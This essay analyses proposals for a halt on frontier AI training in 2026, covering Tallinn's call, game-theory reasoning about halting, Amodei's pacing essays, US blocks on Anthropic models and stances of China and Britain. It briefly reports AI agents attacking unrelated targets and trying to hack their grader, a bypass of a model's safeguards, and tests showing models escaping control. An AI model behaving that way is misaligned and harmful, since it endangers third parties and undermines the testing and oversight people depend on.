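| A tenth | About 1 month's worth | Almost 35 months |

In the first row, the halt's only effect is a sudden jump. In practice research would slow at least somewhat, because researchers learn a lot from full-size training runs and couldn't do any. AI would also stop getting better at helping them, which would weaken the feedback Tallinn describes. But existing models could keep doing research at their present level, so the first row isn't absurd for a halt that banned only the largest runs.

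Larsen and colleagues reply that stored progress makes a halt harmful only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good. The extra time does a lot of good if people use it to improve monitoring and security. Progress might also never jump if governments kept the limits or lifted them gradually. For example, a regulator could double the permitted computing power every three months and test the new models before each increase. Companies would still have their extra chips but couldn't use them all in one training run.

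Ideas are harder to restrict than chips, because a new training method can be a few lines of code, which inspectors can't count. Larsen and colleagues worry that a competitor could steal unused methods and move ahead quickly, or that a company could break the agreement and return to something close to its old trend. They would therefore also limit research on better training methods, and MIRI's draft treaty would ban some of that research. Such a ban would weaken the objection considerably, but it would be the most intrusive part of the law.

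Other ways of slowing AI would also leave companies with resources they could use to advance it later. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on the computing power companies may use for AI research and, as a second choice, delays before they use new models. Dario Amodei has proposed such a delay, in which a company would wait for a period after training a new frontier model before using it to develop more capable AI. Larsen and colleagues point out that under caps, companies could later move computing power back to research, and under delays, they would have unused models waiting. But a delay would directly limit the use of AI to build AI, while Tallinn's proposal, as reported, would let that use continue with existing models. To serve his purpose, a halt would need to restrict that use too.

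## Whether companies and governments would agree to a halt

Tallinn is unlikely to get the halt he wants within the next year. The heads of several AI companies now want AI to advance more slowly, but none of them has offered to stop training. The American government showed that it can act quickly when it took two frontier models off the market in June, but it did so because it was worried about hacking, and it did not restrict training.

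### Why nobody wants to stop first

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, can each halt training or continue. The invented numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

| | B halts | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A trains** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both halt and 1 if both train, so both would rather halt together than race. But if B halts, A gets 4 by training and only 3 by halting, and if B trains, A gets 1 by training and nothing by halting. A does better by training in either case, and so does B, so both train and each gets 1.

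Government penalties could change the result, and so could fear of what AI might do. The next table gives A's results if training carries an expected penalty of 1.5 (the penalty multiplied by the chance that inspectors catch the company), and if training by anyone creates a danger that lowers each company's result by 2.

| What the companies do | Original result for A | With the penalty | With the danger |
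|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A trains, B halts | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| A halts, B trains | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Both train | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

With the penalty, A does better by halting, whether B halts or races. Any expected penalty above 1 would be enough. But if inspectors caught only one violation in four, the penalty itself would have to be more than 4, which is all a company could gain by racing alone.

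Fear of extinction makes A prefer to halt if B halts. But if B trains, A still does better by training, because B has already created the danger. A would halt alone only if its own training added more than 1 to that danger. So the head of an AI company can sincerely fear extinction, support a joint halt and keep training in the meantime.

Verification helps because it lets each company halt on the condition that the other does. If the original numbers are monthly results during a one-year halt, a company that keeps its word earns 3 a month, or 36 in total. A company that cheats earns 4 a month until its competitor finds out and resumes training, and 1 a month after that. Cheating for eight months before being caught also earns 36, so inspectors who uncover it sooner remove the reason to cheat. In practice they would have to be faster still, because the cheating company would keep some of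 its lead after its competitor resumed training.

Agreement is harder with more companies. If each of six companies independently had a 90% chance of keeping its word, there would be only a 53% chance that all six did.

### What the companies have offered

Anthropic described the same problem in June. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), it said a real pause would require major AI companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify. Despite CNA's headline, this was closer to a list of conditions for a pause than a call for one.

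Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

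He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one a company can take alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Altman's promise was the most concrete of these responses, but it concerned inspection and did not commit OpenAI to slow down.

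Amodei's second step may also be illegal without government help, because competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but one of his arguments supports Tallinn's moratorium. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Today's models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Tallinn's moratorium would provide that time and leave today's models available for study.

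### Why Amodei still opposes a halt

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

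The first reason applies to a halt by democratic countries alone. It would be much weaker if China also stopped and inspectors could confirm that it had.

The potential benefits of AI are a stronger objection to a halt. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Roughly 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease, so if he is right, delaying those cures by a year could lead to tens of millions of deaths. But 1% of the world's population is about 82 million people, so a one-year halt that reduced the chance of extinction by even one percentage point could save more lives than the delay would take, before counting future generations.

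The main disagreement is about safety. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the danger very small without stopping, while Tallinn expects extinction unless governments intervene. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts his view more than he argues for it. He also thinks Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry by example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. If even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, the benefit of other companies copying them doesn't justify encouraging the race.

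### Six weeks and 14 days

Amodei did announce two measures that slow Anthropic's own work. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

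Amodei wants a law that sets a similar "speed limit" for every frontier company. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers can use the newest model for 76 of those days. With a 90-day wait, they are always one model behind. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the older model can handle tasks about 60% as long as the newest one can. The longer wait would slow the feedback Tallinn fears but wouldn't stop it.

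| | What Tallinn wants | What Anthropic is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All developers | Anthropic |
| What stops | Training of AI models | Pretraining of one model |
| How long | No period reported | At least six weeks |
| Who enforces it | Presumably governments | Anthropic |
| Use of AI to build AI | "That process needs to stop" | Continues, with a 14-day wait for new frontier models |

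The measures are still more than symbolic. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a company's lead. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities research to alignment and safety.

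Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a one-year halt by American companies alone would use up all of it.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The Business Times asked in September how they would react to slower development, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the idea of legal limits on competitors. They would probably react very differently to a halt with no end date.

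OpenAI is under similar financial pressure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A company that takes that much money will find it hard to stop making new products unless its competitors have to stop too.

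### Which model the government blocked

Tallinn welcomed the blocked release of an Anthropic model as progress. The model was probably Claude Mythos 5, though press reports of his interview don't name it.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had unveiled days earlier. Anthropic said this forced it to take both models down for everyone, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, allowing the model to find software flaws and potentially exploit them.

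DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the government acted under export controls and cited national security. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive American technology, so the order did not directly ban releasing the models to Americans. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Fable 5 returned to the public on 30 June, after 18 days. Mythos 5 was still available only to American organisations that the government had approved, so it fits Tallinn's description better. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* describes the episode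 as a "weekslong dispute" that had been resolved, so Tallinn's example of progress was partly over by July.

This was separate from Anthropic's own decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself announced the model's hacking ability and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws. Until the summer, American companies decided who could use their most powerful models, as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) explains.

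OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to approved customers at the administration's request, but objected that this should not become "the long-term default". By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases. Trump had signed an executive order in June that set up a government review of up to 30 days before a release, but the order described participation as voluntary.

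Blocking a release does not stop training. Anthropic had already trained Mythos 5 when the order arrived, and it has trained stronger models since. A company can also keep using a blocked model in its own research. A long block would cost the company revenue, which might slow its next training run a little.

The June order is more useful to Tallinn as a precedent. It showed that a government can make a leading AI company withdraw its best products almost immediately, without a new law or treaty. But officials acted because of a specific weakness that outside researchers had demonstrated. Nobody can demonstrate extinction in advance, so an emergency order against training would be harder to justify.

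### What Washington wants

Trump's main response to the summer's safety failures was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. The one-page text provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

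Amodei signed the accord but said it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Outside evaluators would make it easier to check compliance with a later agreement to slow down. But a company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty, and the terms Basu describes do not limit training.

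In November, Reuters reported that Trump didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg then quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His condition about China would in principle allow a joint halt, though not one by the United States alone. But his opposition to robust regulation makes any halt seem very unlikely during his presidency unless he changes his mind.

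Congress may push harder once Democrats, who won both houses in the November elections, take control in January 2027. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions. But a bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. A law on testing, outside evaluators or waiting periods seems much more likely than a moratorium, since some of the companies it would bind already support those measures. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

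### China and the international initiatives

China's government has begun to talk about AI in terms closer to Tallinn's. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. That same month, the Chinese news site ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

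Standards for the whole life of a system could cover training, but the agency did not announce a halt. China also has a reason to distrust a halt, since a freeze on all training would keep its companies behind. Chinese negotiators would probably want limits that let those companies catch up first, which American negotiators would resist.

The US and Chinese governments have a starting point for cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials could use it to warn each other about an accident, but it wouldn't show whether anyone was secretly training a model.

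Nuclear arms control gives reasons for both hope and doubt about a halt. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space less than two months later. They did not sign their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles until 1972. The test ban came quickly partly because each side could detect those explosions from a distance, and it left out underground tests, which were harder to verify. Somewhat similarly, very large AI training runs would probably be easier to detect than smaller ones.

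Wider initiatives have required less of governments. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

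Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Tallinn would probably welcome that deadline. But the secretary-general can't impose a framework, and the Security Council could do so only if neither the United States nor China used its veto.

### Britain's reply

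Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, appeared on the same BBC programme as Tallinn on 6 December and rejected calls for a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, reports his argument that no country could pass such a law alone, because much of the race is between the United States and China. Reynolds also said Britain might lose access to the newest models. He thought that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

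Reynolds also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, which he thought would be counterproductive. According to The Guardian, officials also worried that a new regulator might cause the UK AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. That would be a loss, because the institute's tests have produced some of the clearest evidence that models can escape control.

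Reynolds is right that Britain couldn't stop the race alone. If it banned frontier training, American and Chinese companies would carry on elsewhere. But Tallinn was complaining about every government, so Britain's limited power is a reason for it to seek an agreement with others. That limit doesn't show that the danger is small, and Constantin doesn't report Reynolds disputing Tallinn's forecast.

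Whether a British law is worth losing access to new models depends on that forecast. If extinction has a 50% chance without a joint halt and no chance with one, a law that raised the chance of a joint halt by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 35,000 British lives, and over four million worldwide. If the chance of extinction is tiny, or other countries would ignore Britain's example, losing access to new models could easily matter more.

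Testing before release is also different from a halt. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Companies would then have to accept those terms or give up British customers. The European Union already places legal duties on developers of the largest models, but it has more than six times as many people as Britain, so companies have more to lose by leaving. Reynolds's fear is therefore reasonable, though he gave no evidence that a company would leave over a test that many already take voluntarily.

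His position was cautious even compared with what senior British figures had said that week. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become normal, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told MPs that AI had reached a tipping point.

### Whether governments are "nowhere"

Tallinn told the BBC that he didn't think "any government on this planet has now realised" what is coming, as Dina reports. That is too sweeping, because the *Qiushi* essay discusses the possibility he is worried about, and the plan by American and Chinese officials for a hotline for AI incidents suggests they don't see AI as just another product. According to The Brussels Times, he made the more defensible complaint that governments are more aware of the risks but have done little in practice.

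"Nowhere" is close to the truth when measured against what Tallinn wants. None of the measures governments took or announced in 2026, from the June order to the Paris Call, stops or limits a training run. The strongest restricted who could use existing models, and the government relaxed it within weeks. The accord and the Paris Call are voluntary.

Governments have made a start on what a halt would require. Outside evaluators are beginning to work inside some companies, the two leading countries are setting up a way to talk about accidents, and several company leaders have said publicly that they would accept a slower pace if their competitors did too. But there is no penalty for continuing to train, and neither country has a way to check on the other.

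A serious accident could quickly make politicians more afraid, but even then a joint halt would be possible only if each side could tell that the other had stopped. Governments could start building the means to check now, by tracking chips and giving evaluators a legal right of entry, without first agreeing with Tallinn about the odds of extinction.
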